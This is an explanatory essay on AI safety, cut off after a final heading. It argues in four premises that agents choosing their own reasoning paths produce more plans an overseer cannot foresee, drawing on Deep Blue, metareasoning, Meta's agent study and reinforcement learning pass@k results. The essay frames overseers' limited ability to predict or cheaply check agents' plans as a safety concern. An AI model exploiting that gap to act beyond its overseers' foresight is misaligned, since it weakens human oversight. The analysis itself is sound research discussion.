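# How self-chosen reasoning paths enlarge the space of unforeseeable plans

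## The argument and the background it needs

Some problem-solving programs follow steps chosen in advance by a programmer, while others choose their own steps as they work. Suppose a company wants to know why its website has slowed down. One program always runs the same ten checks in the same order, starting with free disk space, memory in use and database response time. It runs all ten even if the first one finds the fault. An AI agent with the same task might begin with the error log, notice that the slow requests all come from one page, open the code behind that page, write a small test, and stop once the test exposes the fault. If the log had been different, the agent would have taken different steps.

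If each of the ten checks ends in a pass or a fail, there are 1,024 possible reports, and the company's engineers could list them all before switching the program on. They could not do this as easily, if at all, for the agent. This difference is the starting point for an argument in AI safety that a system which chooses its own reasoning as it goes can arrive at more plans that nobody overseeing it could have foreseen.

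A plan, in this argument, is any course of action an agent settles on, including an answer or proof if that is what the task calls for. The overseer is whoever must judge in advance what the agent may do, whether a person, an institution or another program. The reasoning path is the sequence of computations the agent performs before it acts, including the order in which it takes up subproblems and the point at which it stops. The ten-check program is a fixed procedure, because its designers set the kinds, order and number of its computations before it was given the problem. The website agent is self-directed, meaning it chooses its next computation, and when to stop, based on what it has computed so far. A plan is unforeseeable if the overseer, with the means it has, could not have listed it in advance as a possibility. Unforeseeability comes in degrees. In an example from *Cognitive uncontainability*,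 an article on Arbital (a site that explains AI safety topics), a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

Developers have a practical reason to build self-directed agents. "You can't hardcode a fixed path for exploring complex topics", according to *How we built our multi agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Each finding changes what is worth looking up next. So in Anthropic's tool, one agent plans the research from the user's question and then starts other agents to search in parallel.

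### How a language model reasons

Most such agents now run on language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in to get the next token. The model therefore processes its own output in the same way as the user's question.

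Inference-time computation is the work a trained model does when somebody uses it, as opposed to during training. The model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it produces. Lilian Weng, in *Why We Think* (2025), estimates this at about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token thus performs about 200 billion operations per token. If the answer has to come in the next token, the model can do only that much computation, however hard the question is. Writing out intermediate steps first lets it do more computation before it answers.

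Those written steps are the chain of thought. In an example from the tutorial *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a model partway through a calculation writes "45 - 12 = 33" and goes on to the next operation. The model doesn't have to store the 33 internally, because it reads the number back with the rest of the text. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that a model learns to write this text before the final answer, with special markers separating the two.

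A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates what a chain of thought does to an answer. The riddle describes something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model immediately answered that it was a sugar cube, then defended that answer line by line. Another wrote a chain of thought that went through the clues, tried a pencil, then coffee beans, then a candle, compared them and settled on the coffee bean. In this example, the coffee bean is the plan, and the reasoning path is the series of candidates and comparisons that preceded it, along with the decision to stop after three candidates.

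At first, people got chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is trained to write them. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), developers first have the model imitate long worked examples, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model R1 for correct final answers. This kind of reward doesn't specify how the model should reach the answer.

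The model also largely determines how long the chain runs. OpenAI's current developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Customers can set a level of effort, but at any given level the models still use more tokens on complex tasks than on simple ones. Because each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, one model may do a hundred times as much work on one question as on another without anyone telling it to. Some models even determine whether to reason at all. Ronacher's example is GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI has published.

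### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

The worry that machines might do things their makers did not foresee predates language models. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that learning machines might develop unforeseen strategies at a pace that would baffle their programmers. The version that AI safety researchers took up came from science fiction. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. According to his account, reprinted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell turned it down with the words, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a far cleverer character would think of. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge applied the same point to history, describing science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across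 the future" when they tried to imagine a world with greater than human intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the safety of advanced AI, made the idea more precise. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that in 1997 became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match (Cardiff University, *Leave it to the Machines?*, 2023). Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in every position could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not play at that level, so they could not have predicted its moves. They gave up that ability when they built a player stronger than themselves.

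Deep Blue's programmers still knew that it would steer towards wins, and they had written the criterion by which it ranked positions. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure of a more capable agent's exact actions while being fairly sure of the result they lead to. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city that the visitor doesn't know. At each junction the visitor has no idea whether the car will turn left or right, yet would bet heavily on arriving at the airport. The visitor knows that the driver wants them to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets, which is enough to predict the destination but not any particular turn.

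Expecting Deep Blue to win without being able to predict its moves is different from plain ignorance, as a thought experiment on Arbital shows. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer playing against it writes down a probability for every legal move, perhaps 5% for each of twenty if the observer has no better idea. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery using those same probabilities. The observer then has the same expectations about any single move from either player, but expects Deep Blue to probably win the game and RandomBlue to probably lose it. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the sensible guess is that it has found something good that the observer missed, and the observer's own prospects get worse. When RandomBlue makes such a move, the lottery has probably landed on a bad one. An observer who had only the list of move probabilities could not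 tell the two players apart, so whatever the observer knows about Deep Blue's strength must come from somewhere else.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the Deep Blue point into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy allows that statistical forecasts can still beat chance. It also assumes that the person predicts without a computer's help. This line of reasoning fails in domains simple enough for the overseer to know the best play already, such as noughts and crosses.

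### The argument in four premises

Deep Blue's moves were unpredictable because it played better than its programmers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the best-known short statement of the claim about reasoning at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in Vancouver in December 2024: "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Dastin, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters, 2024). He compared reasoning systems to the best chess programs, which the best human players cannot predict. In contrast, he said the deep learning that people had become used to was "very predictable", and he likened it to human intuition (*Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, Computing, 2024).

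The chess comparison leaves it unclear what does the work. A top chess program examines far more positions than a grandmaster, and it also plays better, and either fact might explain why its moves come as a surprise. The remark is also about how much a system reasons, not about who steers the reasoning. A fixed procedure can get through an enormous amount of computation without choosing any of it. The argument about self-chosen paths is narrower than Sutskever's remark, because it keeps the resources equal and changes only who picks the computations. It has four premises:

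1. The agent, not its designer, decides during the run which computations to carry out.
2. This brings within reach plans that a fixed procedure with the same resources would not reach.
3. Which plan the agent settles on depends on the path it takes.
4. An overseer can neither list the paths in advance nor work out their result much more cheaply than the agent does.

The conclusion is that self-direction enlarges the set of unforeseeable plans. This is a claim about which plans are possible, so it doesn't by itself imply that a self-directed agent will often surprise its overseer, or that the surprises will be bad. The premises also don't require the agent to be smarter than the overseer, although the Deep Blue example does.

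Premise 1 is compatible with a designer who controls a great deal. The engineers in the website example may have chosen the agent's tools, instructions and budget. But after reading the log, the agent itself chose to open the code behind one page.

Premise 2 needs a definition of reach, since a program that typed at random would eventually produce any plan. A plan counts as reachable if the agent produces it with more than a stated probability within a stated limit on attempts and steps. "The same resources" means the same underlying model, tools and amount of computation, so that differences in computing power don't affect the comparison. If premise 2 were false, self-direction might only give an agent new routes to answers that a fixed procedure would also find.

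The riddle illustrates premise 3. If the model had stopped after its first candidate, it would have answered "a pencil". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes a single chain of thought as fragile, because later steps build on an early mistake. When every path leads to the same plan, an overseer can ignore the path, much as the passenger can ignore the turns on the way to the airport.

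The words "much more cheaply" matter in premise 4 because an overseer could, in principle, always learn an agent's plan by repeating its whole computation. A reader raised this possibility in a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page that uses Deep Blue to draw a rule about approving the designs of other agents. The reader suggested that a person with pencil and paper could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all its computations, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Under premise 4, the overseer has no way to learn the plan with much less work than repeating the computation.

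## What it means for an agent to choose its own reasoning

Under premise 1, the agent decides during the run which computations to carry out. This includes choosing what to think about, as the website agent did when it turned from the error log to the code behind one page. The agent also chose how long to think when it stopped after one revealing test, and how to divide up the job when it made "which page is slow?" a separate problem. A program can control one of these choices while its designers fix the others.

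An agent can choose what to think about without choosing how long to think. The Go program MoGo, for example, chose its moves by simulating many games. Its search method, UCT, used the results so far to pick which line of play to simulate next, but had no rule for when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) point out in *Selecting Computations* that UCT's mathematics comes from a theory of endless repeated trials, so something outside the method, such as a time limit, has to end the search.

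Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that agents have to choose subproblems only because computation is scarce. With enough computation, an agent could plan all the way to its final goal and would need no subgoals. Any scrambled Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and a machine can look up those moves in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves because they work in stages, such as completing one side, but their method fits in a short booklet. An agent with limited computation is in the same position as the human solvers, and it can usually divide a task in more than one way.

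### From fixed-depth search to agents that delegate

The clearest example of a fixed procedure is a game program that searches every line of play to a set depth, in a set order, and then makes the most promising move. Most such programs also prune, skipping a line once earlier results show it can't matter, so even here the results influence what the program computes next. But sound pruning only saves time, and the program still finds a move as good as a full search to that depth would find.

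Developers often have a language model answer the same question several times and then take a vote, choosing the number of answers and the counting rule beforehand. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), a group at Meta, observe in *Thinking Before Thinking* that such methods fix the structure of the computation before it is clear what kind of work the problem needs. How fixed the voting method is depends on how closely one looks, though, because a reasoning model may write a chain of thought for each answer, and nobody sets the content or length of that chain.

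A model has more choice over its reasoning when it also decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the current documentation for Claude, the model decides on each request whether to think before it answers, and how much. Developers cannot set a budget of thinking tokens, but they can set an effort level as soft guidance. At "low" the model skips thinking on simple tasks, and at "high", the default, it almost always thinks. Developers can also set a hard cap on the length of the output, which cuts the model off when it reaches the limit. In a task with many tool calls, the cap applies to each request separately and so doesn't limit the total. On some models, according to Anthropic's help pages, thinking is always on, so the model decides only how much to think.

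Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting affects more than the length of the model's thinking. At higher settings the model also tends to open more files, check its work more thoroughly and get further through a task before it consults the user. The setting influences all of these choices but doesn't determine any of them.

The agents with the most choice over their reasoning delegate work to copies of themselves. In the Recursive Language Model, one of the systems that Dahal and colleagues tested, the model writes code that calls another model on part of the task, then reads the result and continues. Such a call can start a child instance that has its own turns and can make further calls. The agent chooses what to think about, how long to continue and how to split the problem.

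Anthropic's *Building effective agents* divides this scale into workflows and agents. In a workflow, models and tools run "through predefined code paths". In an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Voting and routing are both workflows by this definition. In routing, a model reads a customer's message and sends it to the process for refunds, technical support or general questions. The model chooses, but only among branches that developers wrote, and an overseer could list them all.

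Anthropic's line between workflows and agents doesn't quite match premise 1. The company also classifies as a workflow a system in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks and assigns them to other models, even though nobody defines the subtasks in advance. By the test in premise 1, that system directs itself in choosing subproblems. The company's advice on when to use each design fits the argument better. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict how many steps the work will take.

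### The value of a computation

In the 1960s, decision theorists began to ask how a machine ought to choose its own computations. Hay and colleagues trace the idea to James Matheson and I. J. Good, who both proposed in 1968 that a computation is worth doing if it should improve the decision that follows. Good wanted to use this principle to control search in chess. Reasoning about which computations to do came to be called metareasoning, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it its standard form in the late 1980s.

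The formal account treats thinking as a series of moves in a game. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Learning to select computations* with an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The manager can run simulations, each of which gives a rough idea of the damage to one city, but there isn't time to run them all. The model of this situation is a metalevel decision process, and it has four parts:

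- The states are the manager's beliefs, here a probability distribution over the damage to each city.
- The actions are computations, here one simulation for a chosen city, plus a special action that means "stop thinking and act".
- The transitions describe how the result of each computation changes the beliefs.
- The rewards are a small cost for every computation and, on stopping, the expected worth of the plan that looks best at that moment.

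The value of a computation is how much the agent can expect its final decision to improve if it does this computation now and continues in the best way, minus what it loses by doing all that thinking. An ideal agent always performs the computation with the highest value, and stops thinking when no computation has a positive value.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose an agent has a plan A that it knows to be worth 10. It has also thought of a plan B without working out the details. Examining B would cost 1 and would show it to be worth either 4 or some higher number h, with equal probability. If the agent acts now, it takes A and gets 10. If it examines B, then half the time it finds a 4 and goes back to A, and half the time it finds h and switches. As long as h is above 10, the average result is

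½ × 10 + ½ × h − 1 = 4 + h/2

which is more than 10 only if h is more than 12. With h = 14 the agent can expect 11, so examining B has a value of 1. With h = 11 it can expect 9.5, and it should take A without looking at B, even though there is an even chance that B is the better plan.

An overseer can't find h by observing the world, because h is the agent's own estimate of how good B might turn out to be. Two agents with the same code and goal can have different estimates. One might have an estimate of 14 because of something it read earlier in the run, while the other has an estimate of 11. The agent with the lower estimate always takes A, while the other takes B half the time. Someone who knew the code, the goal and both plans, but not the estimate, couldn't tell whether the agent would ever consider B.

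Which uncertain option an agent should examine first can also depend on the value of an option it already knows everything about. Hay and colleagues give a case with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent knows the exact value of the third. Finding out either uncertain value reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If the known value is low, the agent should start by examining the first option. If the known value is middling, it should start with the second.

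A designer couldn't write down the best stopping time beforehand either. Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. (In the example with h = 14, knowing B's worth for free would raise the expected result from 10 to 12, so at a cost of 1 the limit is two.) An individual run, however, may have no limit. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. If each simulation's cost is low enough, the agent should keep simulating the uncertain option until its successes and failures differ by two. The count can keep returning to a tie, so a run could be any length, though the chance of a long run shrinks rapidly with its length.

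Calculating the true value of a computation usually takes far too much computation itself, because it requires considering everything the agent might think of later. Russell and Wefald therefore assumed that each computation would be the last. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), they report that a program for the board game Othello based on this assumption soundly beat a standard pruned search while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way.

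They also showed that the shortcut is wrong in general. Suppose that examining plan B takes two computations, each with a penalty of 0.5, and that the first gives no information until the second is complete. With h = 14, the pair is still worth 1, but an agent that looks only one computation ahead values the first at −0.5 and never starts. Callaway and colleagues had a program learn from experience how to estimate the value of computations. In a test of when to stop thinking, it came within about 5% of the best possible performance and did 20% better on average than the one-step shortcut. Two agents with the same beliefs will therefore examine different plans if one looks a single computation ahead and the other has learned to look further.

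Today's reasoning models don't normally calculate any such value. They continue or stop according to habits learned in training, which are often poor. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking, where a model keeps reasoning after it has stopped being useful, as a failure to weigh the benefit of further computation against the resources it uses. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that language models have no built-in estimate of how much computation a task needs, and train models to predict this and decide whether a problem is worth attempting. Premise 1 can be true even of a model that makes these decisions badly, because it requires only that the agent choose its computations.

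### Meta's experiment with two self-directed agents

Meta's study, published on 30 September 2026, tested what happens when an agent reasons carefully about these choices. Dahal and colleagues built two agents, each with a controller that assigns work and workers that do it. In the Direct Control Agent, the controller picks each action in a single model call, with access to the whole history of the run. In the Meta-Reasoning Agent, the controller goes through four stages every time, and each stage may take several model calls.

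Suppose the task is a mathematical proof. In the Assess stage, the controller updates a short written account of the run, which might say that the main argument looks promising but one lemma (an intermediate claim) remains unverified. In Propose, it lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or switching to another approach. It doesn't see the remaining budget during this stage, so that the list will include options that would use a lot of it. In Evaluate, it weighs the options against the budget and picks one, judging the value of a computation in ordinary language, without a formula. In Dispatch, it either writes the workers' instructions and decides which earlier results each of them will see, or stops and submits an answer.

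The researchers drew each run as a graph. Each stored piece of work, which they call an artifact, is a point, and an arrow leads from one artifact to another if the controller gave the earlier one to the worker that produced the later one. A fresh attempt has no incoming arrows, and a repair that draws on both a proof and a critique of it has two. The graph is a partial record of the reasoning path, since workers can also get information that the controller didn't give them, for instance by reading files.

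Both agents used the same models and kinds of worker, and had the same limit on model calls. The limit was 100 per problem on three reasoning benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Calls the controller used for deliberation counted towards the limit. The table shows percentage scores, with direct control before the arrow and meta-reasoning after it.

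| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced (30 proofs) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (120 visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (507 long problems) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench (200 programs) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Meta-reasoning did better in all twelve comparisons, though some of the gaps are tiny and one benchmark has only 30 problems. The agents differed more in how much of their call allowance they used. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while meta-reasoning used roughly 89% to 101% across the three models. It could exceed 100% because workers already running when the allowance ran out were allowed to finish. As the allowance on that benchmark rose from 400 to 1,200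 calls, meta-reasoning with GPT-5.5 improved from 64.1% to 71.5%, while direct control stayed near 64%. Stopping early was only part of direct control's problem, since with Opus 4.8 it doubled the calls it used, from 376 to 768, and gained less than three points.

The graphs suggest that the extra calls went into building on earlier results. On the proof problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, meta-reasoning produced about twice as many pieces of work as direct control, but around ten times as many links from earlier results to later work. Agents under direct control could make the same links but mostly didn't. The meta-reasoning runs were also more likely to contain a correct answer, whether or not the agent submitted it. This measure, which the researchers call coverage, rose with Gemini 3.1 Pro by 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini. Meta-reasoning helped agents pick out the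 correct answer in some settings but not in others.

When the number of calls was tightly limited, the extra deliberation could lower scores. At 400 calls on ProgramBench, meta-reasoning with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control, and it was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5. It also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, where an initial look at the runs suggested that further checking had led the agent to second-guess correct answers.

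Both of Meta's agents chose their own next steps and stopping points, as did the commercial coding agents that the study used as further baselines. None of the systems was a fixed procedure, so the scores don't show whether self-direction finds solutions that a fixed procedure would miss. The study is good evidence for premise 1, however. Both agents had the same workers, actions and allowance, and nobody at Meta set how much of the allowance either would use. On the same tasks, one agent stopped after a fifth of its calls, while the other used nearly all of them and built a far denser web of results.

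### How a fixed program can choose

Someone might object that these agents choose nothing, because each is a fixed program whose weights and surrounding code don't change during the run. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) model the thinking agent as a deterministic Turing machine, a standard idealised computer, and note that such a machine can also imitate a randomised one. If the program and its inputs determine every step, the agent seems to have nothing left to decide.

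The objection describes the machinery correctly, but that description is consistent with premise 1. The two kinds of system differ in when the list of computations is settled, and by what. The engineers behind the ten-check program could write down all its computations before anyone had complained about a slow website. With the agent, they could at most write down a rule for picking computations, and the list itself formed during the run, as the log and the test result came in. In a reasoning model, the engineers didn't write even the rule, which came out of training.

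Put this way, the contrast is a matter of degree. Any program with an "if" statement lets a result affect its next step. Routing has a few such branches, and developers write out all of them. An agent that can compose any search query or instruction to a worker has more branches than anyone could write out.

The other objection is that choosing one's computations leads to a regress. Choosing takes computation too, so the agent would have to choose how to choose, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues encountered this problem. They proved that deciding optimally when to think and when to act is at most polynomially harder than the planning problem itself, which complexity theory treats as a modest increase. In practice it still takes appreciably more computation than just solving the planning problem. The agent must therefore divide its time between planning and thinking about planning.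 Deciding how to divide it is a new decision problem that also takes computation, and so leads to another.

Real systems stop the regress by following a rule at some level without reasoning about it. Lin and colleagues had their agent assume at each step that it would never think again afterwards, so the choice took little computation. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) had already asked what share of an agent's resources should go to metareasoning, since those resources are then unavailable for carrying out the solution. Meta's agent used too large a share on metareasoning when it had only 400 calls. The researchers also set its four stages and their order, so the agent can't decide to propose before it assesses.

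So self-direction always depends on something the agent didn't choose. This is compatible with premise 1, which requires only that the agent's own results determine which computations it performs, not that the agent chose the rule connecting the two. An overseer who knows the rule knows something useful, for instance that Meta's agent will assess its situation before it commits to anything. But to work out the actual computations, the overseer also needs the intermediate results, which don't exist until the agent is running.

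### Whether anyone chooses their thoughts

The word "choose" may still seem too strong for a language model that produces one token after another. Philosophers have raised much the same doubt about people. In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Dennett offered a model of deliberation to libertarians about free will, who believe that free choices can't be determined in advance. One part of the model generates considerations, perhaps partly at random. The other part discards those that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest.

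In Dennett's example, Jones has a week to decide between jobs at the University of Chicago and at Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and she chooses Swarthmore based on these. After she has phoned to accept, a seventh occurs to her, and she realises that she would have chosen Chicago if she had thought of it earlier. Someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences could have predicted only that she would choose Swarthmore if just the first six came to mind, and Chicago if the seventh did too. Yet either choice would make sense afterwards, because she would have had reasons for it.

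Dennett also points to the decisions people make about their own deliberation, such as deciding to stop considering a matter or to ignore a line of inquiry. He suggests that these often contribute more to our sense of free will than the final choice does. The metalevel process describes these same decisions with its computations and its stop action.

He then concedes that the randomness, which was meant to please the libertarians, is unnecessary. A generator that is fully determined but has no pattern would serve just as well, and he notes that computers typically get their random numbers this way. Premise 1 doesn't require randomness either. It requires each new step to depend on what came before, so a language model can be self-directed whether its software picks tokens with some randomness or always takes the most probable one.

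In *Mental ballistics* (2003), Galen Strawson argued that hardly any thinking is something we do. He held that we can set our minds to a problem and keep them there, but "the rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens" (quoted in Seli 2017, *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*). On this view, a decision is closer to a rational reflex than to an act. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu contrasts this view with Jerry Fodor's remark that we have "all the leeway in the world" in how we represent the objects of our thought.

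Seli argues that Strawson's standard for control is too strict. Strawson points out that a person who sets out to think of something doesn't know which thought will come. Seli replies that somebody who turns on a washing machine doesn't know exactly how the clothes will tumble either, and that a person who already knew the result of a calculation wouldn't need to do it. Seli adds that if only direct control counted, even the few mental acts Strawson accepts wouldn't qualify.

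Premise 1 doesn't depend on Seli being right. Suppose Strawson is right and a language model is an extreme case of what he describes, where the prompt and the effort setting point it at a problem and the rest just comes. What comes still depends on what the model has already written, and no designer listed it in advance. Strawson's view even makes it harder for an overseer to learn the plan by asking the agent. Jones couldn't have told anyone on Monday that a seventh consideration would occur to her too late, and an agent at the start of a run is no better able to report what it will think of.

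## Whether self-direction brings more plans within reach

Premise 2 is that self-directed reasoning can reach plans that a fixed procedure with the same resources would miss. Whether that is true depends partly on what "reach" means, and researchers disagree partly because they use the word differently.

### Four meanings of "reachable"

In the loosest sense, a plan is reachable if some possible output of the system would amount to it. A language model can output any text up to its length limit, and so can a fixed procedure that asks the same model one question and prints the reply. Both can therefore reach the same plans, so premise 2 is false in this sense.

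Requiring the plan to have a positive probability hardly helps, because a language model gives every possible next token, and therefore every text, a probability above zero. So does a program that types at random. The software around a model often discards the least likely tokens before picking one, which puts some texts out of reach, but operators can switch this off, and it affects fixed and self-directed systems alike. Whether a model can reliably compute the right answer is a separate question, and there are theorems about how that depends on the length of its chain of thought.

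To tell systems apart, researchers limit the number of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem one time in a hundred has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@64 of 47% and a pass@256 of 92%. Since nobody knows p, researchers run n attempts, count the c successes, and compute what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain at least one success:

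pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If one of four attempts succeeds, half of all pairs include that attempt, so the estimate for pass@2 is 50%.

Which of two systems solves more problems can depend on how many attempts they get at each one. Suppose system A always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, while system B has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, A solves 50% and B solves 2%. B is ahead from 35 attempts onwards, and with 100 attempts it solves 87%.

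An agent that uses tools is also limited in how far it can get in one attempt. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore count rounds, each consisting of one action, such as a search, and its result. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each has at most T rounds. At T = 0 the agent has to answer without tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

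Their example is the question "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" An agent with one round can search for the film and learn who directed it, but it then has no round left to look that person up. Repeating the attempt doesn't help, because the second search has to contain the director's name and each new attempt starts without it. The agent might guess the nationality, or the model might remember the director from training and search for that person straight away. But if it knows nothing about the film, it needs two rounds in the same attempt to find the answer without a lucky guess.

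So more attempts can't always make up for too few rounds. A fixed procedure might still work, because a designer could specify both searches in advance: search for the film, extract the director's name, search for that name, answer. The designer chooses the kinds, order and number of computations and leaves only the search terms blank. Such a procedure fails when the question needs different steps, for instance because two films share the title or the film's page doesn't name its director.

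If a task takes five steps and each can be one of ten kinds, there are 100,000 possible sequences. A fixed procedure must either follow one sequence or run many, while an agent that uses each result to choose the next step runs only five steps. This saving is the best reason to expect premise 2 to hold within a budget, but it applies only where the right sequence differs from case to case and early results give some evidence of which one is right.

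### Whether reinforcement learning widens a model's reach

Reasoning models learn much of their skill at self-direction through reinforcement learning. If better self-direction put more plans within reach, one might expect a model to solve problems after this training that it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared models from several families with their base models, which are the same models before reinforcement learning.

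The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them, just as system B overtakes system A. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell.

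With that many attempts, a model could hit on the right number after faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the 25 hardest problems that the base model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of them, at least one chain was sound. They saw the same crossover in programming, where guessing is nearly hopeless because a solution has to pass a set of tests. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning paths it already had, but doesn't give it new ones. By contrast, imitating a stronger model raised a small model's scores at every number of attempts.

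Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by examining individual problems. They selected 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong when it always took the most probable token, but that its trained version got right. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and its average pass@4 was already 60%. In a related experiment, much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the format the grader expected. But when they trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

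These comparisons don't test premise 2 directly, because a base model also writes its own chain of thought and decides when to end it, so both sides of each comparison are self-directed to some degree. But the results do show that we can't conclude that more plans are within a model's reach just because it reasons better.

### Overtraining and curricula

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the narrowing comes from how developers allocate training. A model in training typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the best estimate of the success rate p is 1/8, and at that rate the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in 700 trillion. More training on this problem therefore can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it does make the model favour whichever successful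 routes it happened to take, at the expense of the others.

They saw this drawback in their own training run. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others later stopped being solved, so the real gain wasn't visible in the total.

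Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks they tried. The gains were modest, at most 0.4 points on three benchmarks and ten points, or three problems, on AIME 2025, a short competition set.

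GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same problem, so when every attempt fails there is no difference to learn from. To deal with this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, first had the model attempt each problem up to 256 times to find its limits. They picked 20 problems near those limits, had the model imitate worked reasoning from a teacher, and then went back to reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times.

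Across five models, this curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model failed to solve a test problem within 256 attempts. The curriculum turned 226 of these failures into successes but created 38 new failures, leaving 350. Self-direction can't be credited with the whole gain, because the models first saw a teacher's reasoning. The effect of ordinary reinforcement learning varied by model. It raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, including from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, but lowered it on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4% with a Llama model.

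### A small gain with tools

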